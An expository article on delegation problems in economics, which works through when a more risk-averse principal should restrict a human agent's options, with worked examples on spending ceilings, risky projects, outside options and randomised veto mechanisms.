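# Risk aversion as a reason to restrict an agent's options in delegation problems

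## Delegation, the status quo and what it means to be more risk-averse

In economics, a delegation problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on a better-informed party, the agent, to make a choice whose consequences the principal bears. The principal cannot pay the agent for good choices and can only decide in advance which choices to allow. Legislatures delegate to agencies in this way, and firms to their managers. The usual reason to limit the agent is that the two want different things, but they may also differ in how much risk they will accept. Whether a cautious principal should restrict a bolder agent more tightly depends a good deal on what "more risk-averse" means.

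Suppose a company's head office must decide how much one division spends on new equipment. The division's manager knows how much spending demand justifies, but head office does not. The manager draws a fixed salary and likes running a large, well-equipped division. The justified sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 (in thousands). Head office wants to spend exactly that sum, while the manager always wants to spend 25 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between actual spending and the sum it wants. If head office lets the manager spend freely, it loses 25² = 625 every time. If it ignores the manager and spends 50, it loses about 833 on average. A spending ceiling of 75 reduces the average loss to about 417. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates a classical result that no other rule does better. If the manager wanted to spend at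 least 50 more than was justified, head office would do best to spend 50 without consulting the manager.

Under the ceiling, the division spends only 75 when demand justifies 90, although both sides would have liked more. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that head office should accept this because a manager with a higher ceiling would use the extra room too often. Head office must also hold to its rule. A manager who spends 60 has in effect revealed that demand justifies 35, and head office would then like to cut the budget to 35, but a manager who expected the cut would have asked for more in the first place. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Delegation puts the agent's information to use but also lets the agent steer the decision.

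### Holmström's formulation

Bengt Holmström set out the general problem in a Stanford doctoral thesis of the late 1970s and an article of 1984, which Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, place at the head of their reading list on the subject. Write θ for the state, meaning the fact that the agent knows and the principal does not. Write A for the set of all available options, u(a, θ) for the principal's utility from option a in state θ, and v(a, θ) for the agent's. The principal announces a delegation set D, a part of A from which the agent may choose. The agent observes θ and picks the option in D with the highest v; call it a\*(θ). The principal therefore looks for the set D that solves

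max E[u(a\*(θ), θ)] over all D ⊆ A,

where E is the average over the states the principal thinks possible. This is, with the letters changed, the formula in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026). No payment appears in it. Hajiaghayi and Shin give examples of why that is realistic: a public regulator may have no power beyond accepting or rejecting a private firm's proposal, and an investor may rely on an adviser whose pay does not depend on the investor's returns. A principal grants full discretion when D leaves out nothing, or leaves out only options that no principal would want chosen.

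Often one option is to change nothing, as when the customer buys nothing or the investor turns the product down. This is the status quo option, a0. Every other option is a new option.

A principal need not simply hand over a list. A mechanism is a committed rule under which the agent reports a state and the rule turns the report into an option, or into a lottery over options. Write m(θ) for what the rule gives when the agent reports θ. The mechanism is incentive compatible if the agent does best by reporting truthfully:

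v(m(θ), θ) ≥ v(m(θ′), θ) for every true state θ and every possible report θ′,

with v standing for the agent's expected utility where m gives a lottery. The difference from a delegation set is smaller than it looks. An agent who picks a report is picking from the menu of everything the rule might give, so a mechanism without lotteries is a delegation set under another description. Lotteries do enlarge the menu. Most of the literature rules them out, as *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) remarks, and for agents like the equipment manager that often costs the principal nothing.

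Ruling out lotteries does more harm when the agent has state-independent preferences, that is, ranks the options in the same way whatever the state. Hu and Lei (2025), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, mention prosecutors who seek a favourable ruling however serious the crime, and financial advisers who push the product with the higher commission. For such an agent, v depends only on a. Incentive compatibility then requires every report to give the agent the same expected utility, because otherwise the agent would make the report with the highest expected utility in every state. Without lotteries, and if the agent is never indifferent between two options, only a rule that always gives the same option meets this condition.

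### Comparing two attitudes to risk

The equipment manager and head office differ in how much they want to spend. To isolate a difference in caution, economists start with lotteries over money and use expected utility, in which a person attaches a utility to each sum and ranks lotteries by their average utility. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery. The risk premium is the lottery's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, which is the amount the person would give up to avoid the risk.

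Suppose the agent's utility is v = x, where x is a sum of money, the principal's is u = √x, and each faces an even chance of 0 or 100. The agent is risk-neutral, with an expected utility of 50, a certainty equivalent of 50 and a risk premium of zero. The principal's expected utility is ½·√0 + ½·√100 = 5. Since √25 = 5, the principal's certainty equivalent is 25 and the risk premium is 50 − 25 = 25.

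One lottery cannot settle who is more cautious in general. The usual local measure is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion,

r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

The second derivative u″ measures how sharply the utility curve bends, but its size also depends on the scale of u, which is arbitrary because multiplying u by ten changes no choices. Dividing by the slope u′ removes this dependence and gives the coefficient r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), which is 1/(2x) for u = √x and zero for v = x. For a small risk with average zero and variance σ², the premium is close to ½σ²r(x). Someone with utility √x who holds 100 and faces a coin toss to win or lose 10 should therefore pay about ½ · 100 · 1/200 = 0.25 to avoid it. The exact figure is 0.2506.

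Pratt, in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1992), a reprint of an article of 1964, tied this local measure to choices over risks of any size. Take two utility functions for money, u and v, both increasing. Pratt's theorem makes the following conditions equivalent:

- u = h(v) for some increasing concave function h, that is, one whose slope is positive but never rises;
- the coefficient of risk aversion of u is at least that of v at every x;
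- for every lottery, the certainty equivalent under u is no higher than under v, so that the risk premium is at least as large.

In the example h is the square root. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* gives a short proof. Differentiating u = h(v) twice shows that the coefficient of u equals the coefficient of v minus (h″/h′)·v′. Since h′ and v′ are positive, u has the higher coefficient everywhere exactly when h″ is nowhere positive, which is to say when h is concave. For certainty equivalents the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average:

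CE under u = v⁻¹(h⁻¹(E[h(v)])) ≤ v⁻¹(h⁻¹(h(E[v]))) = v⁻¹(E[v]) = CE under v.

The middle step applies the inverse of h to both sides of Jensen's inequality, which keeps its direction only because h is increasing. The same notes show, as a consequence, that when two investors divide their wealth between a safe and a risky asset, the more risk-averse investor never puts more into the risky asset than the other does.

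### What an increasing transformation rules out

Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, adds in brackets when stating the theorem that the concave function is "necessarily increasing", which means that the two utility functions rank sure outcomes alike. This is automatic for money, because everyone prefers more of it, but it is a real restriction when the options are policies, projects or bundles of goods. Karni (1981), in *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion*, credits Kihlstrom and Mirman with the observation that one can compare two people's attitudes to such risks only if they rank the sure outcomes identically, and adds that Arrow and Pratt had no need to mention it. Bommier, Chassagnon and Le Grand (2010), in *Comparative Risk Aversion*, find the condition convincing because, if a change in a utility function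 also alters how a person ranks sure outcomes, its effect on behaviour does not isolate the effect of risk aversion.

Suppose that u = h(v) for every option in every state, with h increasing, and that an agent who knows θ knows exactly what each option will bring. In each state, the agent's favourite option is then also the principal's, so full discretion gives the principal the best attainable result, however curved h is. The principal's greater risk aversion is therefore no reason to restrict this agent.

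The principal and the agent can disagree only if some risk remains when the agent chooses. Suppose again that the agent's utility is v = x and the principal's is u = √x, and that the agent chooses between an even chance of 0 or 100 and a sure sum s. The gamble is worth a sure 50 to the agent but only a sure 25 to the principal. Both therefore prefer the gamble when s is below 25 and the sure sum when s is above 50, but they disagree when s is between 25 and 50. With s = 30, for example, the agent gambles, while the principal would rather have the 30. A principal who knew that s lay in this range would gain by forbidding the gamble. If the agent knew the gamble's outcome before choosing, the two would no longer disagree, because both would want the gamble when it was about to pay 100 and the 30 when it was not.

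Bommier and colleagues question whether comparing certainty equivalents is enough to show that one person is more risk-averse than another. A certainty equivalent compares a risk with no risk at all, whereas most real choices are between a larger risk and a smaller one. Someone with uniformly lower certainty equivalents may still not be more averse to every increase in risk. Their counterexamples use a family of utility functions common in work on saving, which separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time and in general departs from expected utility. Under expected utility, the weaker comparison, by certainty equivalents, and the stronger one, by all increases in risk, seem to agree. *Risk aversion over finite domains* shows that they are equivalent in that setting when there are finitely many outcomes, even if the outcomes are not sums of money. Since delegation models nearly always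 assume expected utility, the concave transformation is a sensible way to compare risk aversion in them.

### Concave but not increasing

Some of the models nevertheless use the yardstick in a looser way. Hu and Lei call the principal more risk-averse if, in each state, u is a strictly concave transformation of v over the new options. They do not require the transformation to be increasing. In their main worked case options and states are numbers, and

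v = a, u = −(a − θ)².

The agent wants the highest a available. The principal wants a to match the state. Since v is simply a, the transformation is h(t) = −(t − θ)², which bends downward everywhere but rises only as far as t = θ and falls after that. (It also changes with the state, so there is strictly one h for each θ.)

When θ is 0.3, the agent prefers a sure 0.8 to a sure 0.3. The principal prefers 0.3, which gives a payoff of 0 rather than −0.25. The two therefore disagree about sure options, which Pratt's theorem would not allow.

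Other parts of the theorem also fail. An even chance of 0.1 or 0.5 gives the principal an expected payoff of −0.04, and so does either 0.1 or 0.5 for certain. The lottery thus has two certainty equivalents, one below the agent's 0.3 and one above. The coefficient −u″/u′ equals 1/(θ − a), which is negative whenever a exceeds θ. Read naively, this would make the principal risk-loving there, although the utility function is concave throughout.

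Jensen's inequality itself survives. Between the even chance of 0.1 or 0.5 and a sure 0.3, the agent is indifferent and the principal strictly prefers the sure option. The same holds for any lottery over new options and the sure new option that the agent likes equally well. One line of algebra shows how much of the principal's loss is caution and how much is plain disagreement:

E[u] = −(E[a] − θ)² − Var(a).

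The variance term is the loss from risk, and the first term is the loss from an average that differs from the state. If every option on the menu is certain, the variance is zero and only the first term remains, so a principal of this kind who restricts the menu does so because the agent wants too much. "More risk-averse" here therefore covers a taste for moderation as well as a dislike of risk, and a result that relies on it is weaker evidence that caution is a reason to restrict options than one would expect from the name.

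Some conflicts of interest are also not concave transformations, even in this loose sense. When demand justifies 50, the equipment manager's ideal is 75, so the manager finds 50 and 100 equally good because each is 25 away. Head office loses nothing at 50 but 2,500 at 100, so its payoff can't be a function h of the manager's, since h would have to give two different values for the same input.

### Leaving the status quo out of the comparison

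Hu and Lei compare risk aversion only over new options because including a0 can eliminate the delegation problem. Suppose the principal were more risk-averse than the agent over all options, including a0, and the agent's utilities had no gaps. The principal could then replace every lottery in a mechanism with a sure option that the agent values equally. This would leave the agent's incentives unchanged and make the principal better off, so the best mechanism would contain no lotteries. But without lotteries, an agent with state-independent preferences generally reveals nothing, so the principal could not use the agent's knowledge.

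Some option has to be exempt from the concave transformation, and the status quo, a0, is the natural candidate. Let a0 give the agent 0 and the principal −0.1 in every state, and let θ be 0.9. An even chance of a0 or the new option 0.8 gives the agent 0.4 on average, the same as the sure option 0.4. The principal gets ½(−0.1) + ½(−0.01) = −0.055 from the lottery and −0.25 from the sure option. The principal dislikes every gamble among new options but prefers this gamble to the sure option, because one of its two outcomes is the status quo, whose value does not depend on matching the state.

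Hu and Lei support the exemption on economic and psychological grounds. Economically, a customer who declines a purchase can put the money to the same alternative use however well the product would have suited them, so it is often realistic to assume that the payoff from a0 does not vary with θ. For the psychological support, they cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people see keeping the status quo as different in kind from choosing something new, and Bartling and Fischbacher's finding that people often feel more responsible for a change they have made. This support is looser, because it makes some difference in attitude plausible but does not show that people are more cautious than their agents about new options and less so about a0. The form of the assumption still matters, because it leaves the principal only one kind of lottery worth using, between a single new option and the status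 quo, and Hu and Lei's theorem on veto mechanisms depends on it.

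## A risky project the agent knows more about

An example with only one new option can separate a difference in caution from every other conflict of interest. Suppose the principal owns a small firm and the agent manages it. The agent can leave things as they are, which earns the firm 36 for certain (in thousands, say), or start a project that earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Only the agent knows the chance of success, p, which is the state θ. The principal knows that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both care only about what the firm earns and want it to earn more. The agent is risk-neutral, and the principal is more risk-averse in the strict sense of Pratt's theorem.

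The agent starts the project when its average earnings, 100p, exceed 36, or when p is above 0.36. If the principal's utility u is scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, which changes no choices, the project gives the principal an expected utility of p. The principal therefore prefers the project to the status quo when p is above s, where s = u(36). A risk-neutral principal has s = 0.36 and agrees with the agent in every case. Risk aversion raises s. If u is the square root, s = √36/√100 = 0.6, and if u is the cube root, s is about 0.711. When p is between 0.36 and s, the agent starts the project but the principal would prefer the status quo.

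### Ban or discretion

The principal would like to allow the project only when p is above s, but cannot check p, and an agent who knew that p was 0.4 would report 0.8. The practical choice is therefore between allowing the project and banning it. (The principal could also order the agent to start the project whatever p is. This gives an expected utility of 0.5 and is always worse than discretion, because the agent turns down only projects with p below 0.36, which the principal wants to turn down as well.)

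A ban gives the principal s. Discretion gives s in the 36 per cent of cases in which the agent keeps the status quo, and p in the others:

0.36s + ∫ p dp (from 0.36 to 1) = 0.36s + 0.4352.

The value of discretion minus the value of the ban is thus 0.4352 − 0.64s = 0.64(0.68 − s), so the ban is better exactly when s exceeds 0.68. This threshold is the average p among the projects the agent takes, halfway between 0.36 and 1. The ban matters only when the agent would have taken the project, and it then replaces an average 68 per cent chance of success with a sure 36.

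| Principal's utility | s = value of a ban | Value of discretion | Value if the principal knew p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.360 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Square root | 0.600 | 0.651 | 0.680 |
| Cube root | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.753 |

The square-root principal allows the project, even though the agent will sometimes start it when the chance of success, p, is between 0.36 and 0.6 and the principal would rather it didn't. Those projects lower the principal's expected utility by about 0.029, but projects with p above 0.6 raise it by 0.080. For the cube-root principal, the range of unwanted projects is wider and the range of wanted ones narrower, so the loss is 0.062 and the gain only 0.042. Letting the agent decide is worth as much as a certain 42.4 to the square-root principal and a certain 33.0 to the cube-root principal. Either can get 36 for certain by banning the project, so the cube-root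 principal bans it. Among utilities of the form x to the power k, the principal allows the project only when k is above about 0.377.

Greater risk aversion therefore justifies a restriction only if the gap in risk aversion outweighs the value of what the agent knows, and that value can vary a good deal while the gap stays fixed. If p were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, its average would still be 0.5, but the average among the projects the agent takes would fall to 0.53, and the square-root principal would ban the project. An agent who knew only that the average was 0.5 would take the project every time, and any principal with s above 0.5 would ban it. If the agent knew in advance whether the project would succeed, no principal would want a ban.

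### Why a lottery over the two options does not help

The principal might hope for something between a ban and discretion, such as a rule that approves the project with a probability that depends on the agent's report. Let q be the probability of the project after some report. An agent with chance of success p then expects

36 + q(100p − 36).

When p is above 0.36 the bracket is positive, so the agent wants the highest q on offer, whether p is 0.37 or 0.99. When p is below 0.36 the agent wants the lowest. An incentive compatible mechanism can therefore use only two probabilities, a high one, q₁, for every p above 0.36 and a low one, q₀, for every p below it. The principal's expected utility is

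s + 0.64q₁(0.68 − s) − 0.36q₀(s − 0.18).

Since s is at least 0.36, the last term can only lower the principal's payoff, so the principal sets q₀ = 0. The middle term rises with q₁ if s is below 0.68 and falls with it if s is above. The best q₁ is therefore 1 (discretion) in the first case and 0 (a ban) in the second. Lotteries do as well as these two options only at s = 0.68, and they never do better.

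The principal wants to know how strongly the agent favours the project, but the agent can freely exaggerate. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, illustrate this problem with two voters choosing between two alternatives, each of whom cares either a little or a lot. Ideally, the voter who cares more would win a tied vote, but with a single decision both would claim to care a lot, so they can do no better than toss a coin. With two decisions, each voter can say which one matters more and has good reason to answer truthfully. Jackson and Sonnenschein extend this to many independent decisions by giving each person a quota for each kind of report, based on how often that kind of preference occurs. As the number of decisions grows, the loss from private information becomes negligible.

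A quota would also help with the project. Suppose the agent has two such projects, with independent chances of success, and may start at most one. The agent starts the better of the two if its p is above 0.36, and the average p among the projects started rises from 0.68 to 0.73. The cube-root principal, who would ban either project on its own, gains by permitting one of the two. With very many projects and a quota of 40 per cent, the agent would start almost exactly those with p above 0.6, as the square-root principal wants. These calculations assume, as Jackson and Sonnenschein do, that utilities from separate decisions add up. A principal who cared about total earnings would get a separate benefit from spreading risk over many projects.

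Setting the quota requires knowing how often good projects come along. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a principal who lacks this knowledge and wants the highest expected payoff that a mechanism can guarantee, whatever the joint distribution of states across decisions. If payoffs add up across decisions and the conflict of interest takes a similar form in each, that principal gains nothing from linking them. The paper contrasts this with Frankel (2016), where the principal knows the distribution and linking even a few decisions can help. A firm that sees hundreds of similar projects can therefore consider a quota instead of a ban, but a quota may not help a firm that faces a new kind of project.

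The case against lotteries also depends on knowing the distribution, because the principal's payoff is taken as an average over p. *Delegation without Priors* examines a principal who has no such distribution in mind and judges a rule by its largest regret, the most it can fall short of what the principal would achieve by knowing the state. In one example, the options are numbers and the agent always wants an option ½ higher than the principal does. The best fixed delegation set leaves a regret of up to ¼. The principal can reduce this to 3/16 by imposing the option ¼ with probability one third and otherwise letting the agent choose anything between ½ and 1.

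Under the same criterion, it is worth using a lottery to decide whether to permit the project. For the square-root principal, discretion leads to a regret of up to 0.24, when p is just above 0.36 and the agent goes ahead. A ban leads to a regret of up to 0.4, when p is 1. If the principal permits the project with probability 0.625, the largest regret falls to 0.15, at both values of p. Whether randomising helps therefore depends on the principal's objective as well as the number of options. With a second new option, lotteries can be useful even to a principal who maximises expected utility, as in Hu and Lei's model of a randomised veto.

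### Outside options and attitudes to risk

So far the agent's boldness has been a matter of taste, but it can equally come from having an outside option to fall back on. In 2025 Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer proved that having one makes a person's behaviour less risk-averse, and that an outside option can explain any reduction in risk aversion, apart from some technically awkward cases.

Let v be a person's utility without the outside option. The person chooses among lotteries, sees what the chosen lottery pays, and may then exchange the result for the outside option. The value of the outside option, k, is measured in units of utility. It may be random, but it does not depend on the lottery. A result x is then worth v(x) or k, whichever is greater, so the person chooses as if the utility of x were

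V(x) = E[max{v(x), k}],

with the average taken over the possible values of k. For any given k, the function max{v, k} is flat until v reaches k and rises one for one after that. It is therefore convex in v, meaning that its slope never falls, and an average of convex functions is convex too. The slope of V with respect to v is the probability that the outside option is worth no more than v, which can only go up as v goes up. V is thus an increasing convex transformation of v, and by Pratt's theorem, read in the opposite direction, the person behaves as someone less risk-averse would. An outside option softens bad results and leaves the best ones as they were, so a gamble loses some of its sting.

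There is an exact formula when the results and the outside option are sums of money and the functions are smooth. If r(x) is the person's coefficient of absolute risk aversion and G(x) is the probability that the outside option pays x or less, the coefficient revealed by the person's choices is

r(x) − G′(x)/G(x).

The proof of the converse reverses the same construction. If a utility V is less risk-averse than v, then by Pratt's theorem V is an increasing convex transformation of v, so its slope with respect to v is never negative and never falls. Dividing this slope by its highest value gives numbers between 0 and 1 that never fall as v rises, so they can serve as a cumulative probability distribution. An outside option with this distribution turns v into V, up to a change of scale. The proof assumes that both utilities have an upper bound and that V nowhere rises infinitely faster than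 v, which rules out little of practical interest.

A principal who sees an agent take large risks therefore cannot tell from those choices alone whether the agent likes risk or has a fallback. The choices do set a lower limit on the agent's own risk aversion, since a fallback can only make the agent look less risk-averse than they are. Curello and colleagues also found that, unlike outside options, other changes that turn each result into a lottery, such as adding an unrelated gamble to the person's wealth, do not make every person less risk-averse.

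In some models of risky choice, Pratt's concave transformation is not a sufficient test of greater caution. Whitmeyer (2026), in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, considers an investor who divides wealth between a safe and a risky asset to maximise its expected rate of growth. Applying a concave transformation to the assets' returns can make this investor bolder. If the safe asset returns 1 and the risky one returns ½ or 4 with equal probability, the investor puts five sixths of the wealth into the risky asset. If every return is replaced with its square root, the investor puts in everything. Outside options still have the expected effect on boldness. When the investor can exchange each asset's return for an outside option, the share in the risky asset never falls, provided that the outside option has some chance of being worse than any given return. Whitmeyer proves a similar result for another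 such model, in which paying attention to the state takes effort and people choose how much to learn before acting.

### A fallback for the agent alone

Return to the project and give the agent a private fallback, perhaps a standing job offer, that is worth as much to the agent as earnings of 28. The agent would use it only after a failure, since 28 is less than 36. The principal still gets nothing from a failed project. The agent now starts the project when

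100p + 28(1 − p) > 36,

which holds when p is above 8/72, or about 0.111. The average p among the projects the agent takes falls from 0.68 to 0.556. Since the square-root principal's s is 0.6, discretion is now worse than a ban, at 0.560 against 0.6. The principal who used to allow the project bans it, although the project, the agent's knowledge and both parties' tastes are all unchanged.

A fallback smaller than 28 can also have this effect. For a fallback worth f, with f below 36, the average p among the projects taken is (68 − f)/(100 − f), which drops below 0.6 once f exceeds 20. The fallback also hurts a risk-neutral principal, but less. With f = 28, average earnings under discretion fall from 56.5 to 53.4, still far more than the 36 from a ban, so a risk-neutral principal still allows the project. The fallback therefore leads to a ban only if the principal is somewhat risk-averse.

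The agent's fallback also widens the gap between the two parties because it is private, so it makes only the agent bolder. Suppose instead that the firm could sell the equipment from a failed project for 28, and both parties cared about that money. This would make both of them bolder. The square-root principal's utility after a failure would be √0.28 ≈ 0.529 instead of 0, and the principal would want the project whenever p was above 0.150. The agent's limit would again be 0.111, so the two would hardly disagree, and the principal would allow the project.

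The principal can decide whether to ban the project without knowing why the agent is bold. An agent with no fallback and a utility of x to the power 2.15 would also start the project whenever p is at least about 0.111, and the principal would respond the same way. But the reason matters if the principal has other remedies, such as changing the agent's pay.

Some evidence suggests that people with better fallbacks take more risks on their employers' behalf. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers’ Outside Options and Financial Risk*, measured American bankers' job prospects by hiring at other institutions where their former co-workers had gone. An improvement of one standard deviation in these prospects raised the growth of a bank's lending to borrowers below investment grade by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The banks did not seem to charge more interest to make up for the extra risk. In a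 smaller sample that matched loans to individual bankers, a deterioration in the borrower's condition made the banker more likely to leave the bank, but an equally large improvement in job prospects cancelled 80 to 86 per cent of this effect. The increase in risk came mainly from younger bankers, who change jobs more often.

The effect on lending growth is small, at 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation. It is also causal only if hiring elsewhere did not just reflect a lending boom that the banks shared. When Kecht and Schneider controlled for lending at the connected banks, their estimates hardly changed. Their explanation differs somewhat from the theorem, in which the person sees the result before deciding whether to take the outside option. In their model, a banker escapes punishment by leaving before the loan goes bad. The banks in the model also respond differently from the principal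 in the project example. They dismiss fewer bankers after defaults, because the threat of dismissal deters less and replacing staff is expensive. The study therefore supports the claim that private fallbacks encourage risk-taking, but it did not test whether cautious employers react by narrowing what their staff may do.

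## An adviser who always wants the bolder policy

A lottery can help the principal when there is a second new option, because the principal can then attach a risk to whichever new option the agent likes more. In Hu and Lei's opening example, a policy maker (the principal) can keep the current policy, a0, or adopt a new one, either mild (a1) or aggressive (a2). The mild policy suits state θ1 and the aggressive policy suits state θ2. The two states are equally likely, and only a political adviser (the agent) knows which one holds.

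| Payoff | Status quo a0 | Mild policy a1 | Aggressive policy a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy maker in state θ1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Policy maker in state θ2 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Adviser in either state | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The adviser always wants the bolder policy, and these preferences do not depend on the state. The adviser's payoffs are expected utilities, so they reflect an attitude to risk as well as a ranking of the policies. This adviser is indifferent between the mild policy for certain and an even chance of the aggressive policy or no change.

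A policy maker who knew the state would get 1 every time. An adviser choosing from a menu of policies, however, picks the boldest one in both states. If that is a1 or a2, it suits the state only half the time, and the policy maker expects ½ · 1 + ½ · (−3) = −1. A ceiling like the one for the equipment manager would not help, since this adviser would always choose the boldest policy it allowed. The only menu that avoids the loss contains a0 alone and gives 0, so without lotteries the policy maker can do no better than ignore the adviser and keep the status quo.

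### A veto half the time

The policy maker can instead promise to approve the mild policy if the adviser proposes it, and to toss a coin between approving the aggressive policy and keeping a0 if the adviser proposes that one. The adviser now expects 1 from either proposal and so has nothing to gain from proposing the wrong one. Models of this kind assume that an indifferent agent tells the truth. The policy maker then gets 1 in state θ1 and ½ in state θ2, an average of ¾. The adviser gets 1, which is also better than the status quo.

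No other incentive compatible rule gives the policy maker more than ¾. Any such rule must give this adviser the same expected utility, w, after both reports. For a given w, the policy maker can choose the best lottery in each state separately, because the rule stays incentive compatible as long as each lottery is worth w to the adviser. The policy maker then chooses the best w.

Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities of the mild and the aggressive policy, so that p1 + 2p2 = w. In state θ1 the policy maker expects

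p1 − 3p2 = w − 5p2

and so wants p2 to be as small as possible. If w is at most 1, p2 can be zero, and the payoff is w. If w is above 1, p2 must be at least w − 1, because p1 and p2 cannot add up to more than 1, and the payoff is at most 5 − 4w. In state θ2 the policy maker expects

−3p1 + p2 = w/2 − 3.5p1,

which is highest when p1 is zero, for a payoff of w/2.

Averaged over the two states, the policy maker's best payoff is 0.75w for w up to 1 and 2.5 − 1.75w for larger w, so it peaks at 0.75 when w = 1. The best lotteries are then the mild policy for certain in θ1 and an equal chance of the aggressive policy or the status quo in θ2. This is the rule the policy maker promised.

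### Rejecting proposals known to be good

This promise is awkward to keep. Under this rule the adviser proposes the aggressive policy only when it is suitable, so the policy maker knows that every aggressive proposal is good and would like to approve them all. But the policy maker has to reject half of them, because an adviser who expected approval every time would propose the aggressive policy in both states.

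Hu and Lei adapted their example from Lipnowski and Ravid's *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020), in which a think tank advises a lawmaker who makes no promise and does whatever seems best after hearing the advice. With the payoffs above, the policy maker adopts a new policy only when at least 75 per cent sure that it is suitable, since ¾ · 1 + ¼ · (−3) = 0. In the equilibrium that Lipnowski and Ravid describe, the adviser recommends the aggressive policy whenever it is suitable, and also one third of the time when the mild policy is suitable. An aggressive recommendation is then right exactly three quarters of the time. The policy maker is therefore indifferent about following it and does so half the time, which makes the adviser indifferent between the two recommendations.

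The policy maker approves half of the aggressive proposals with or without the promise, but the quality of those proposals differs. Without the promise, a quarter of them are wrong, and the policy maker's expected payoff from approving one is zero. The policy maker then gains only from mild recommendations, which the adviser makes one third of the time, so the policy maker's payoff is 1/3. No other equilibrium without a promise gives the policy maker more.

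The adviser would also like to commit in advance to the same pattern of recommendations. The policy maker would still be indifferent about the aggressive policy and, on the usual assumption about ties, would approve it every time. The adviser's expected payoff would then be 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 2 = 5/3.

| Who can make a binding promise | Adviser's payoff | Policy maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1/3 |
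| The adviser | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| The policy maker | 1 | 3/4 |

### The general theorem

A veto mechanism is a rule that answers each report either with one new option for certain or with a lottery between one new option and the status quo. The chance of the status quo, which Hu and Lei call the veto probability, can differ from report to report. A rule without lotteries also counts, since its veto probabilities are all zero or one. Hu and Lei's theorem has three assumptions:

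- the agent has state-independent preferences;
- in each state θ, u(a, θ) = hθ(v(a)) for every new option a, where hθ is strictly concave;
- the agent's utilities from the new options form a connected set, meaning an interval without gaps.

Any optimal mechanism is then a veto mechanism.

The proof starts as it did in the example. Truthful reporting requires that every report give the agent the same expected utility w, and for a given w the principal can choose the best lottery in each state separately. Take any lottery that gives the agent w, and let p0 be the probability it assigns to the status quo. Splitting off the status quo, the principal's expected utility in state θ is

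p0 · u(a0, θ) + (1 − p0) · E[hθ(v(a))],

where the average E covers only the new options in the lottery.

Let v̄ be the agent's average utility from those new options. By Jensen's inequality,

E[hθ(v(a))] ≤ hθ(v̄).

An average of numbers from an interval lies in the same interval, so the third assumption ensures that some new option a′ gives the agent exactly v̄. The principal can now take all the other new options out of the lottery and give their combined probability to a′. The agent still expects p0 · v(a0) + (1 − p0) · v̄ = w and has no new reason to lie. The principal expects

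p0 · u(a0, θ) + (1 − p0) · u(a′, θ),

which is strictly more than before if the agent valued the original new options differently. A rule that mixes such options in states of positive probability therefore cannot be optimal. (If the agent values two new options equally, so does the principal, because u depends on a new option only through v. Mixing those two would do no harm and no good.)

The quadratic model from the first section illustrates the replacement. The agent's utility from a new option a is a, the principal's is −(a − θ)², and the status quo gives the agent 0 and the principal −0.1. In state θ = 0.9, consider a lottery with a half chance of the status quo and a quarter chance each of 0.6 and 1. The agent's expected payoff is 0.4 and the principal's is −0.075. If the principal replaces 0.6 and 1 with their average, 0.8, the agent still expects 0.4, but the principal's expected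 payoff rises to −0.055.

The proof holds p0 fixed, so it shows how to improve the outcome when the principal approves something but leaves open how often the principal should veto, or whether to veto at all. It uses the principal's greater caution only to rule out gambles among new options. In Hu and Lei's solution for a continuous range of policies, the best rule is sometimes to impose a single policy without asking the agent anything.

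### The picture behind the proof

The theorem is easier to remember as a drawing. For a given state, each option is a point, with the agent's utility on the horizontal axis and the principal's on the vertical axis. The new options lie along the graph of hθ, which is an arch or part of one. The status quo is a separate point. A lottery between two options lies on the straight line segment that joins them, and the probabilities determine where.

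For each level of the agent's utility, the principal wants the highest point that any lottery can reach. These points form the upper concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that passes through or above every option, like a string pulled tight over them. From the status quo, the envelope runs straight to the arch, meets it at a tangent and follows it from there. The curved part stays on the arch because a straight line between two points of the arch runs below it, which is Jensen's inequality again. On the straight part, the principal mixes the status quo with the new option at the point of tangency. On the curved part, the principal uses a single new option and no lottery.

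In the quadratic example with θ = 0.9, suppose that the new options run from 0 to 1. The line from the status quo, at (0, −0.1), touches the arch where the two have the same slope:

(0.1 − (a − 0.9)²)/a = 2(0.9 − a).

This simplifies to a² = 0.71, so the point of contact is about 0.843. To give the agent a utility of 0.4, the principal should approve 0.843 about 47 per cent of the time and otherwise keep the status quo. This yields −0.0541, slightly better than the −0.055 from an even chance of 0.8. For any agent utility between 0 and 0.843, the principal would use the same new option in this state and change only the veto probability.

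Whether there is a straight part depends on where the status quo lies. If the status quo's point is below the arch, the string never touches it, and the principal never vetoes in that state. If the point is above the arch and the agent ranks the status quo somewhere in the middle of the new options, there is a straight segment on each side of the point. Each level of agent utility still involves only one of these segments.

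Lipnowski and Ravid also use envelopes, but they plot the adviser's payoff against the lawmaker's belief. An adviser who can commit may join any two points on that graph, while one who can't may join only points at the same height, because every message must give the same payoff to an adviser who is free to send any of them.

### Why the status quo has to be exempt

If the concave relation also covered a0, and the agent's utilities had no gaps, the principal would have no use for lotteries and would generally learn nothing. In the picture, the status quo would be another point on the arch, and the string would have no straight part.

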